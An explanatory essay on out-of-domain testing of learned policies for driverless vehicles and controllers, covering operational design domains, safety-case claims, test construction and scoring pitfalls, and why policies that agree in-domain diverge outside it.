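# Testing a learned policy outside its design domain, and what the results mean for an assurance argument

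## Design domains, learned policies and assurance arguments

Out-of-domain testing means running an automated system under conditions its makers did not design it for and recording what it does. Engineers use it on driverless vehicles, robots and other systems that learn their behaviour from data. The results are hard to interpret because the makers of such a system normally claim safety only for stated operating conditions, and the tests fall outside them.

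A manufacturer might, for example, design a small driverless delivery vehicle for dry public roads at speeds up to 40 km/h, train it on recordings and in simulation, and then have to convince a regulator that it can run without a driver. Rain, snow and faster roads would be outside the vehicle's design domain.

### Policies and design domains

The vehicle chooses its actions using a learned policy, a trained function that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Here the observations are camera images, speed and route, and the actions are steering and braking. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes over many trials. For this setting, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write the policy as π: S → A, a map from states S to actions A. Training selects π from a set Π of candidate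 policies to maximize reward.

The contents of Π depend on the policy architecture, which includes the type of network, its inputs, any memory, the output layer, and any rules or planner around it. One delivery vehicle might convert each camera frame directly into a steering angle. Another might keep several seconds of past frames in memory, output a list of nearby objects, and leave the braking to a conventional planner. Both can learn from the same recordings and drive similarly on a dry road.

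A system's design domain, in full its operational design domain (ODD), is the set of operating conditions stated for it. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the car industry's vocabulary for driving automation. It covers the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example in the standard is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, using only prescribed roads.

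The boundary of a domain is less sharp than these examples suggest. Under J3016, a vehicle does not necessarily leave its domain when it meets a short stretch of faded lane markings, since the system may be able to compensate until the markings return. It is similarly unclear whether a puddle on an otherwise dry street takes the delivery vehicle out of its domain. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so that two engineering teams can interpret the same domain differently.

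In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), safety researchers at the University of York, use a wider term, "operational domain model", that also fits ships, robots and aircraft. They treat the ODD as its automotive counterpart. SAE defines the domain by what the designers intended, while the York researchers define it as the scope within which someone can demonstrate acceptable safety. For example, a maker can intend a vehicle for all dry roads long before anyone can demonstrate that it is safe on them.

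### Four regions that rarely coincide

People often talk about "the conditions the vehicle is made for" as if this were a single set. It can mean any of these:

- the written domain, which the maker sets down in a document (dry roads, up to 40 km/h);
- the training distribution, which consists of the conditions the policy met in training, with their frequencies;
- the conditions that the policy can in fact handle, which nobody knows exactly;
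- the conditions met in use, whose frequencies engineers call the operational profile.

Hodge and colleagues draw part of this as a diagram. A large area, W, stands for everything the system could experience. It contains C, the design domain. The region M is the learned model's approximation of C. Some of C lies outside M because the developers did not collect enough data there or collected faulty data. M also has holes, labelled B, where data existed but training failed to produce the right behaviour.

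Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images belongs to C but may fall outside M. A hole of type B appears when the developers choose the training settings with the best overall score, but the resulting model never learns one particular sign, and the average score does not reveal this.

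The diagram has no region for actual use, which can differ from every region it does show. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads that someone imports to Britain, where the vehicles, the weather and the road layout differ from what the designers expected. For the delivery vehicle, four invented conditions show how a condition can fall inside one of the remaining regions but outside another.

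| Condition | In the written domain? | In the training data? | Can the policy handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road with loose gravel after resurfacing | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Wet road, which the recording cars met on rainy days | No | Yes | Often |
| Dry road, cyclist towing a trailer | Yes | Yes, a few seconds | No |
| Dry road at 45 km/h | No | No | Probably |

The gravel road is the troublesome case because the maker has promised safety on dry, low-speed roads, but the policy has never encountered a road like this one.

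The table also shows why "out of distribution" and "out of domain" are different properties. The gravel road is out of distribution but inside the domain. The wet road is in distribution but outside the domain, although Hodge and colleagues list the absence of out-of-domain material as one sign of good training data. A document defines the domain, so the maker can move its boundary by editing the document, without changing how the vehicle drives. The training distribution depends on the data, and conditions can be more or less within it, since some fill thousands of hours of recordings and others a few seconds. Retraining on new recordings changes the distribution but not the document. An alarm for unfamiliar camera images could therefore go off on the gravel road and give no warning on the wet one.

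Unfamiliarity is also harder to define for a policy than for an image classifier, because a policy acts on its environment, and the way the environment responds can be unfamiliar too. Hodge and colleagues separate shifts in what the system observes, such as driving at night after training by day, from shifts in how the environment behaves, such as a change in tyre friction. Rain causes both, since it puts reflections in the camera image and lengthens the braking distance. A thin film of water may lengthen the braking distance while barely changing the image.

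Engineers tend to judge difficulty by human standards because nobody knows exactly which conditions a policy can handle. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024), a position paper for the SAFECOMP safety conference, argues that this is a mistake. People describe a domain in terms of road layouts, weather and other road users, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers. Its own operating domain, the set of inputs on which it performs properly, need not follow human categories. Fog and rain are hard for a human driver and may or may not be hard for the network. A painted wall is easy for a human to recognise, but the paper includes a photograph of street art that YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, classified as a bus. The paper also cites the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification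 of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path.

They conclude that a more detailed written domain, more edge cases and more training data will close some gaps without removing the mismatch, and may give engineers false confidence. They propose that engineers instead use the human description to design and train the model, then probe the trained model to find where it performs badly, and use those gaps to write a refined description for safety analysis. Engineers would retrain the model only where a gap carries severe risk and no other part of the system can compensate for it.

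Ryan and McDermid present no experiment and admit they do not know how feasible the plan is. Someone would have to translate gaps in a space of pixel values into terms a safety engineer can use, such as "cyclists with trailers". A monitor would need a rule for brief lapses, which may be harmless. Each retraining could change the real domain and invalidate the analysis. The two examples show that mismatches exist, and one of them contributed to a death, but they do not show how common mismatches are inside a carefully specified domain.

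### A list of limits, or a region drawn from data

Most makers state a domain as a list of limits. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards body, gives the example of a motorway system restricted to a four-lane divided road in dry conditions. The international standard *Road Vehicles* supplies a hierarchy of conditions for building such lists. A fully automated vehicle, level 5 on SAE's scale, has no limits to list. Shakeri makes the entries precise by writing each one as a statement that compares one attribute with a permitted value, such as "road type = motorway", "pedestrians present = false" or "speed ≤ 60 km/h". At any time and place each statement is true or false, and the vehicle is inside its domain when all of them are true. The delivery vehicle's limits could be written as "surface = dry" and "speed ≤ 40 km/h", once someone has defined how much water makes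 a road wet.

Lists of this kind are easy to read and check, but they treat each condition separately. Suppose the maker adds slopes up to 12 per cent and loads up to 200 kg. Each limit may be sensible by itself, but together they permit a fully loaded vehicle to go downhill at 40 km/h, when it may be unable to stop in time. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the taxonomy of a domain, which is its parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which is how the parameters constrain one another. For instance, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The researchers argue that experts can often set the ranges but can hardly write down the interrelations in advance where complex processes such as weather drive them.

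They therefore derive the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition that belongs to the domain becomes an anchor point xᵢ, with a bell-shaped function αᵢ around it that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x the method combines these into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside when the score reaches a threshold ζ, which the method sets from held-out data and a stated allowance for wrongly excluded conditions. Recorded conditions known to lie outside must score below ζ by a margin. If one scores too high, the procedure shrinks the bell that contributes most and repeats the check. The resulting region can take almost any shape, so it can exclude the steep, fast, heavily loaded corner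 that the list included. Christensen and colleagues tried the method on synthetic benchmarks and on one aviation case.

One drawback of drawing the region from recordings is that it can extend only a little way beyond the recorded conditions. If the recordings contain no gravel, the delivery vehicle's domain will probably exclude the gravel road. Excluding the road is more honest than claiming to cover it without data, but it helps in operation only if the vehicle can tell that it has reached gravel. Somebody also still has to decide which recorded conditions count as inside the domain.

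The region also doesn't record how often conditions occur, since repeated visits to one condition leave the region's shape unchanged. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, models frequency by attaching probabilities to a structured description of everything that can occur in the domain. The modeller states how often each feature occurs and how features depend on one another (it is usually warmer in summer), and an algorithm completes the joint distribution. He applies this to automatic train operation, but his simplest illustration is a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one with the proportions reversed measures 86 per cent. At Germany's actual ratio of about three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

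Neither tester made an error. Each score depends on both the classifier and the mix of pictures used to test it, just as a driving score depends on both the policy and the mix of roads. Wiesbrock's approach makes the mix explicit, but it requires real frequencies, which a maker can only estimate before the vehicle is in service.

### What the maker claims

To persuade the regulator, the maker writes an assurance argument, a structured case that links a claim to evidence through stated reasoning and assumptions. When the claim concerns safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case. Regulators increasingly ask for one. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027, includes a safety case review, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

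For the delivery vehicle, the claim might be that it is sufficiently safe on dry roads at up to 40 km/h. The reasoning could follow the pattern that Hawkins and colleagues recommend: identify the hazardous scenarios that can arise in those conditions, and show that the design deals with each. Simulation runs, track tests and reviews of the training data supply the evidence. The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that the tested software is the software on the road, that the test track resembles the streets, and that the list of scenarios is complete. The last assumption cannot fully hold because, as Hawkins and colleagues accept, nobody can specify every scenario on an urban street. A scenario that nobody identified is neither assessed nor mitigated.

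An in-domain claim of this kind is conditional: if the vehicle is operating within its design domain, the risk is acceptable. The claim does not cover conditions outside the domain, so if the domain includes only dry roads, a skid on a wet road does not contradict it. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* also requires the vehicle to detect when it is no longer within the domain and to reach a safe state. The maker must therefore make separate claims to the regulator about these abilities, supported by their own evidence.

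Suppose the vehicle maker has two candidate policies with different architectures and the same record on dry roads. When an engineer floods the test track, one policy slows down early and stops at the junction, while the other drives through it at 40 km/h. Someone on the safety team wants to record the result as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or its support. The project manager objects that the claim is about dry roads, that both policies have identical dry-road evidence, and that nobody has proposed driving the vehicle in the wet. The manager is right about the logic of the claim, so the safety team would have to explain why a result from outside the domain matters.

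## How an out-of-domain test is built and scored

The engineer who flooded the track ran each policy only once, so either result could have been luck. Nobody measured the water's depth or checked that the vehicle carried the same load both times. The safety team needs a test that someone else could repeat before it can argue about what the result means.

### Building the test

The engineer first chooses which limit to cross and how far. The delivery vehicle's domain requires a dry surface, so she might vary the depth of water from 0 to 4 mm in steps of 1 mm. The series starts at zero so that the first test is inside the domain. Small steps are useful because a vehicle caught in a shower will meet 1 mm of water before it meets 4 mm.

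The tester changes only the road surface and keeps the junction, load, tyres, approach speed, lighting and software version fixed. If she waits for a rainy evening instead of wetting the road with a hose, the light changes too, and she cannot tell which change affected the results. It also helps to vary something that should make no difference, such as the day of the week, because if the results change, something is wrong with the test.

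The test conditions also have to be new to the policy. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a test in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, that failed this requirement. The researchers reserved random seeds 10,000 to 10,019 for testing. By default, MetaDrive divides the seed by 100 and uses the remainder to pick a scenario, so these seeds produced scenarios 0 to 19, which the policies had already trained on. The two methods compared looked equally bad, and about 40 per cent of runs ended in a "catastrophe", meaning accident costs above four times the permitted budget. After the researchers corrected the setting, the rates in medium traffic were 41 and 26 per cent.

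Next, the engineer should write down the acceptance criterion before the first run. It should state what safety requires, which may differ from what training rewarded. If training rewarded the vehicle for ending up near the stop line, she might also require that it has stopped sliding by the time it gets there.

The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the tester needs to detect. If a policy passes a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 90 per cent pass rate over 100 runs, this is 3 percentage points, so two policies have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

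A test result depends partly on chance in training, which repeated runs of a single trained policy can't measure. Tetteh and Fleming trained their method five times for heavy traffic, changing only the random seed. The catastrophe rate averaged 31 per cent, but one of the five policies reached 55 per cent. Comparing architectures therefore requires several trained copies of each, but a test for one particular vehicle needs to use the copy that will be installed in it.

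Finally, the engineer should report the result at every step as well as the average. These are invented pass rates for two policies:

| Water depth | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 99% | 99% |
| 1 mm | 97% | 90% |
| 2 mm | 95% | 80% |
| 3 mm | 93% | 70% |
| 4 mm | 16% | 61% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

Policy A performs well in a light shower but fails abruptly in deeper water, while policy B gets steadily worse from the first millimetre of water. A vehicle using policy A therefore has to recognise water deeper than 3 mm reliably, and one using policy B should stop as soon as the road is wet.

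### Unfamiliar, or merely difficult

Suppose a policy passes 99 per cent of dry runs at a junction and 80 per cent of runs there in 2 mm of water. Comparing the two, much as the driving benchmark Fail2Drive compares paired routes, shows that the water caused the drop but not why. The policy may never have seen a wet road and may misinterpret the reflections, or it may interpret the scene correctly but do worse because braking takes longer on wet roads, which makes them harder for any driver.

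To separate these explanations, the engineer has to run a second policy, trained on wet roads, on the same wet track. The test is in-domain for that policy. If the second policy also passes 80 per cent, the condition is difficult and unfamiliarity did not lower the first policy's score. If it passes 97 per cent, most of the first policy's drop comes from unfamiliarity.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, published enough results to make this comparison. They used five reinforcement-learning algorithms, each with and without an added forecast of how soon the car might crash or leave the road, which makes ten methods. They trained every method separately on scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and on scenarios from NuPlan, a dataset from which they took drives in Boston, using four random seeds. They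 then tested all the resulting policies on 1,000 fresh scenarios from each dataset. Neither dataset is a declared design domain, but each is familiar to one group of policies and new to the other. Averaged over the ten methods, the share of scenarios in which the car reached its destination was:

| | Tested on Waymo | Tested on NuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo | 84.7% | 68.0% |
| Trained on NuPlan | 72.1% | 74.7% |

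Which training dataset appears to produce more adaptable policies depends on the comparison. Moving from their own dataset to the other, the Waymo-trained policies lose 16.7 points and the NuPlan-trained policies lose 2.6, which suggests that training on NuPlan produces much more adaptable policies. Comparing both groups on the same test favors training on Waymo instead. The NuPlan-trained policies finish 12.6 points behind the Waymo-trained policies on Waymo scenarios, but the Waymo-trained policies finish 6.7 points behind the NuPlan-trained policies on NuPlan scenarios.

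The two readings disagree because NuPlan is harder. Policies trained and tested on NuPlan score 10 points lower than policies trained and tested on Waymo. Each drop is the sum of a difference in difficulty and a cost of unfamiliarity:

- Waymo to NuPlan: 16.7 = 10.0 + 6.7
- NuPlan to Waymo: 2.6 = −10.0 + 12.6

The NuPlan-trained policies moved to an easier test, which hid most of what unfamiliarity cost them.

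Keswani and Bhattacharyya also conclude that the Waymo-trained policies transfer better, and suggest that more diverse training data is the reason. Waymo scenarios average about 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in NuPlan, and have longer routes and more intersections. They may be right, but comparing two datasets cannot establish this because the datasets differ in other ways too. For example, NuPlan scenarios contain nearly twice as many pedestrians. The transfer results also vary a lot between methods, which the averages don't show.

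Sometimes unfamiliarity has almost no effect on a policy's score. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained five policies on different collections of maps and tested each on five targets, including individual cities. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, the policies' average scores ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740. Scores varied far more by test location, averaging 0.544 in Las Vegas and 0.82 to 0.83 in the other NuPlan cities. Even the policy trained only on Las Vegas had no real advantage there. A team that trained elsewhere and tested only in Las Vegas would have seen a large drop and could easily have attributed it to the unfamiliar streets.

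This result has limits. Each combination of policy and location used about 100 scenarios, so the test could miss a home advantage of a few points. The policies received exact positions for roads and vehicles instead of camera images, which removes one of the main ways a new city can cause a policy to make errors. The other vehicles replayed recorded journeys without reacting. Wu and colleagues also found a fault in one of their measures by checking it against recorded human drivers. It marked those drivers as off the road several times more often in Boston and Pittsburgh than elsewhere, largely because of errors in the converted maps.

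Statisticians have proposed finer divisions of a drop. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits it into three parts: more of the hard cases that were already common in training, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a two-part division,

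E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the loss, 0 and 1 stand for the old and new conditions, and Z is the average loss for a given input. The bracketed term measures the effect of a changed mix of inputs, such as a test route with more busy junctions. The remaining term measures the effect of the same input leading to a different outcome, as when a junction looks the same but the car takes longer to stop. The method then searches for subgroups with an especially large drop in performance. Both methods concern predictive models. A driving policy also influences what it encounters next, so it may have caused part of any change in the mix.

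### A grid of 1,152 stunt turns

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested G-Maneuver, a controller that performs J-turns. In a J-turn, the car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. G-Maneuver produces a five-phase schedule, with fixed pedal and steering commands for each phase and triggers for moving to the next. The two most important triggers are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to counter-steer.

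The method behind it comes from *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025). Language-model agents revise the schedule after each simulated attempt. The reported success rate with a sedan was 90.11 per cent, counting every attempt that ended within 10 degrees of a half-turn as a success.

The developers had tuned the controller on dry asphalt from a single starting state. To decide what else to vary, Chandra Shekar and colleagues began with physical limits such as the grip of the tyres. For each limit they asked how the car could exceed it, which measurement would reveal this, which control decision would cause it, and which conditions would make that decision more likely. They ended up with six variables:

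- weather (clear, cloudy, fog or rain), with road friction between 0.9 and 0.6;
- the wait between placing the car in the simulator and starting the turn (0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 seconds), which affects how far the car has settled on its suspension;
- the reverse speed that triggers steering (6, 10, 14 or 18 m/s);
- the heading change that triggers counter-steering (75, 90 or 105 degrees);
- day or night;
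- how long the simulation continues after the turn (0, 5 or 10 seconds).

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations, each run once. The last two variables were checks on the test itself, since neither should affect the turn, and neither did. For example, acceptance was 16.8 per cent by day and 17.0 per cent at night. The grid therefore effectively contains 192 different conditions, each run six times, and gives less independent evidence than 1,152 trials would suggest.

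The researchers accepted a trial if it met two requirements. The car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. It also had to be settled when the controller handed back control, with little rotation or sideways sliding during the last half-second.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turned less than 170° | 666 | 57.8% |
| Turned more than 190° | 271 | 23.5% |
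| Completed the turn but was still rotating or sliding | 20 | 1.7% |
| Accepted | 195 | 16.9% |

The cars completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7 per cent). Of the cars that turned too little, 299 turned less than 30 degrees.

Six of the twelve trigger combinations in the grid produced no accepted trials. At a reverse speed of 10 m/s, acceptance was between 37.5 and 56.2 per cent and rose when counter-steering began later. At 6 m/s, only the earliest counter-steering produced accepted trials. The best value of one trigger depends on the other, so varying them one at a time could miss this pattern. Testing a single combination could have given an acceptance rate anywhere from 0 to 56.2 per cent.

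The number of runs in a full grid grows quickly, so the researchers also tried a more selective search. It started with the extreme combinations, narrowed down each boundary between success and failure, probed the middle of the grid, and then explored around every success. It found 181 of the 195 accepted trials using 631 runs. It missed two small areas of occasional success at high reverse speeds even though it had tried every value of every variable at least once, so trying every value is a weak standard of coverage.

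The choice of score changed the conclusions more than the search did. The simulator's score allowed a heading error of up to 25 degrees and measured the heading at the end of the whole run, so it counted any movement after the controller had finished. By that score, the best combination was an 18 m/s reverse speed with counter-steering at 105 degrees, which had a success rate of 54.2 per cent. The same combination never succeeded by the researchers' test. The typical car had turned only 158 degrees when the controller handed back control, and it coasted the rest of the way.

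By the simulator's score, 156 trials succeeded, and by the researchers' test, 195 did, but only 80 trials passed both. The overall averages would not have shown this problem. The simulator's score was less strict about the angle, but 73 otherwise acceptable trials failed it because of collision warnings raised while the scene was resetting.

### What explains the drop

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute the fall from 90.11 to 18.7 per cent to the test conditions, and the further fall to 16.9 per cent to the requirement that the car be settled. The comparison lacks a matched run, so it doesn't cleanly separate the two effects. The 90.11 per cent figure appears to include attempts made while the language-model agents were still adjusting the schedule. It also applies only to the sedan, and the figure for a sports coupé was 70.57 per cent. A proper baseline would come from running one finished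 schedule repeatedly under the original conditions and applying the new acceptance test.

The "test conditions" also include the controller's two triggers. A trigger of 18 m/s occurs only if someone sets it, unlike rain, which a car can encounter on the road. The grid therefore measures how sensitive the controller is to its own settings as well as to its surroundings.

The published counts allow a rough breakdown of the failures. With the best pair of triggers, the acceptance rate rises from 16.9 to 56.2 per cent, or 54 of 96 trials. All 24 trials that started after only half a second failed, when the car had probably not settled on its suspension. Without them, the rate is 54 of 72, or 75 per cent. Only 14 fog trials succeeded in the entire grid, so excluding fog as well leaves 54 trials, of which at least 40 and possibly all succeeded. With good triggers, a settled car and no fog, the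 controller therefore passes 74 to 100 per cent of trials, which is compatible with the original 90.11 per cent.

By this calculation, poor triggers account for about 39 points of the 73-point drop and the half-second wait for about 19. Because the causes interact, removing them in a different order would change these shares. Picking the best triggers after seeing the results also makes the controller look better than it is. Still, ordinary weather changes explain much less of the drop than a reader would infer from the headline figures.

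Even the effect of fog is uncertain. Acceptance was 4.9 per cent in fog and about 20 per cent in clear weather, but the fog trials also began with the car rolling at 0.49 m/s. Acceptance in rain was 22.6 per cent, which is surprising because rain had the lowest friction. The simulator may be partly responsible. When the researchers compared it with two J-turns by a real car, the angles agreed well but the forces did not. The simulated cars experienced sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, so the simulator is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a slippery road.

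The grid also lies outside the training conditions rather than outside a design domain, because nobody had declared a design domain for G-Maneuver. If a maker declared one that included rain, the rain trials would be in-domain tests of a policy that had not been trained in rain. The 16.9 per cent figure does not estimate how often the controller would succeed in use, because the grid gives every combination equal weight. Using a harsh test to support a claim about milder conditions requires further assumptions.

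### Low accident rates and small drops

A policy can avoid most accidents by hardly moving. Tetteh and Fleming tested simulated racing cars on tracks with barricades. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that increases the penalty for collisions when they exceed a budget, had a catastrophe rate of 2 per cent on new tracks. Their own method, which adds warnings from a model that compares images with text descriptions, had a rate of 8 per cent. They explain that the PPO-Lagrangian cars made almost no progress and had an average task score of about 0.10.

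Their explanation is reasonable, but it applies equally to their own method, which averaged 0.07 on the same tracks. They credit their method with real progress because it scored about 32 in training, but that score may include the image model's training bonus, which could add up to 100 points per episode. The accident rates also come from few runs, with one catastrophe in 40 for the standard method and eight in 100 for theirs. Neither rate is good evidence of how safely these policies would drive if they made more progress.

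Wu and colleagues warn that overly cautious driving can inflate a benchmark score. One remedy is to report progress alongside safety, as they do for a set of rare and difficult scenarios. Their policy scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route.

Measuring only task success creates the opposite problem, because a safe stop counts as a failure. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's study, a car succeeds if it reaches its destination. One of their Waymo-trained policies succeeded in only 49 per cent of NuPlan scenarios, the worst result of the ten, but left the road in only 4 per cent, the best result. On average it completed about half of the route, so many of its failures may have been cars that stopped or ran out of time. The maker of a delivery vehicle might want it to stop early when it meets a flooded road.

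It is therefore better to count the outcomes separately. Here are three invented policies, each with 100 runs on a flooded road:

| | Finished safely | Stopped safely | Had an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Policy B | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Policy C | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Policy B has the highest success rate. Policy C has the fewest accidents, but it never leaves the depot. From all three columns, the safety team can see that policy A is probably the one to investigate further. They would still have to define a safe stop, since stopping in a live traffic lane may not be safe.

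The size of a drop can also mislead, because a policy that starts with a low score has less to lose. Two of Keswani and Bhattacharyya's Waymo-trained policies both reached their destination in 56 per cent of NuPlan scenarios. The first had fallen from 67 per cent on Waymo, a loss of 11 points or 16 per cent of its original score, and the second from 93 per cent, a loss of 37 points or 40 per cent. The first policy was therefore worse on Waymo and no better on NuPlan, where its average penalty for crashes and leaving the road was more than five times as high as the second's (9.70 against 1.79). Ranking the two by their drop would still make the first look much more robust.

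Absolute and relative drops can also rank policies differently. A policy that falls from 90 to 72 per cent loses 18 points, a fifth of its score, while one that falls from 40 to 26 per cent loses only 14 points but more than a third of its score. For safety, comparing failures is often clearer. A fall from 99.9 to 99 per cent success is less than one point, but it means ten times as many failures. A report of a drop should therefore give both success rates and the number of runs used to measure each.

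## Why policies that agree inside the domain diverge outside it

Suppose repeated tests confirm what the engineer saw on the flooded track. The two policies drive alike on dry roads, but only one slows down in standing water. This is partly because the training data did not determine what a policy should do in water. The rest of the explanation depends on how each network extrapolates beyond its data, how its errors affect what it observes next, and which features of a dry road it learned to rely on.

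### Many functions fit the same data

Training picks a policy that scores well from a set of candidates. If thousands of candidates score equally well, something incidental determines which one is picked, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions with about the same error on fresh data from the training distribution.

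One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network. In it, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so case counts from those weeks determine the growth rate but not β or D separately. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with under 5 per cent. When they fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value for D. A clinical estimate of D would have helped in a way that more case counts from the same weeks could not.

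They found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed between copies. They then tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on severely degraded versions from ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
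| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The spread in their accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs, though it was still small on photographs with altered brightness. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on degraded ones, and its accuracy on one kind of degradation did not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

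Copies can also all fail in the same way instead of diverging. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they suspected. Any copy trained on those images would probably learn to use the ink, so all of them would probably fail on unmarked skin. Comparing several trained copies can reveal behavior that the data did not determine, but it will miss an error that every copy learned from the data.

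Their medical experiments more closely resemble testing at the edge of a design domain. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one.

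These networks are all predictors. Policies are harder to compare because the same policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained robot-arm policies on the same demonstrations with different seeds. With ACT, one type of policy, the copies with seed 0 succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts, against 27 or 28 for each of the other seeds. But when the researchers tested the same trained copies twice, the outcome changed for 40 of 120 object placements. They consider the evidence for a lasting seed effect weak, partly because they singled out seed 0 after seeing the results. With SmolVLA, a pretrained policy, the copies differed mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. The demonstrations began with some idle time, and some copies had apparently learned to wait more than others.

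A maker might respond by training many copies from different random seeds and keeping the one that does best outside the domain, but that copy may do well only on the test used to select it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a mathematical proof guarantees that a small change to an image cannot alter a network's answer. For handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6 per cent. For another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds also raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

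Another response is to train for agreement. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers policies that choose actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The paper proves that raising the temperature in proportion to the disagreement between value estimates limits how far the resulting policies can differ. This makes training more repeatable, but it can't supply missing information about wet roads, so the policies may agree there and all be wrong.

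Architecture affects a policy's behavior outside the domain more than the seed does, because it determines which functions the policy can represent and which ones training reaches easily. Two architectures can fit the same data closely but extrapolate differently beyond it.

### Past the edge of the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces. Beyond the last bend, the final piece continues in a straight line.

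Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that this happens close to the data as well as far away. They take a point x₀ = tv, which lies a distance t from the origin in the direction v, and move it a further step h in the same direction. As t grows, the change in the network's output approaches a constant multiple of the step:

f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → β_v × h

The slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers two-layer networks trained to minimize squared error in an idealized setting (infinite width, a particular random start and infinitely small training steps). In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the output outside the training range.

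A straight continuation is correct if the true relationship is a straight line. Even then, Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires training data that covers every direction from the origin, and their networks did much worse when some directions were missing. More generally, according to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a ReLU network can continue correctly without limit if the true function consists of straight pieces and all its corners lie inside the training range. A braking rule that becomes steeper at 25 m/s would fail this condition if the data stopped at 20 m/s.

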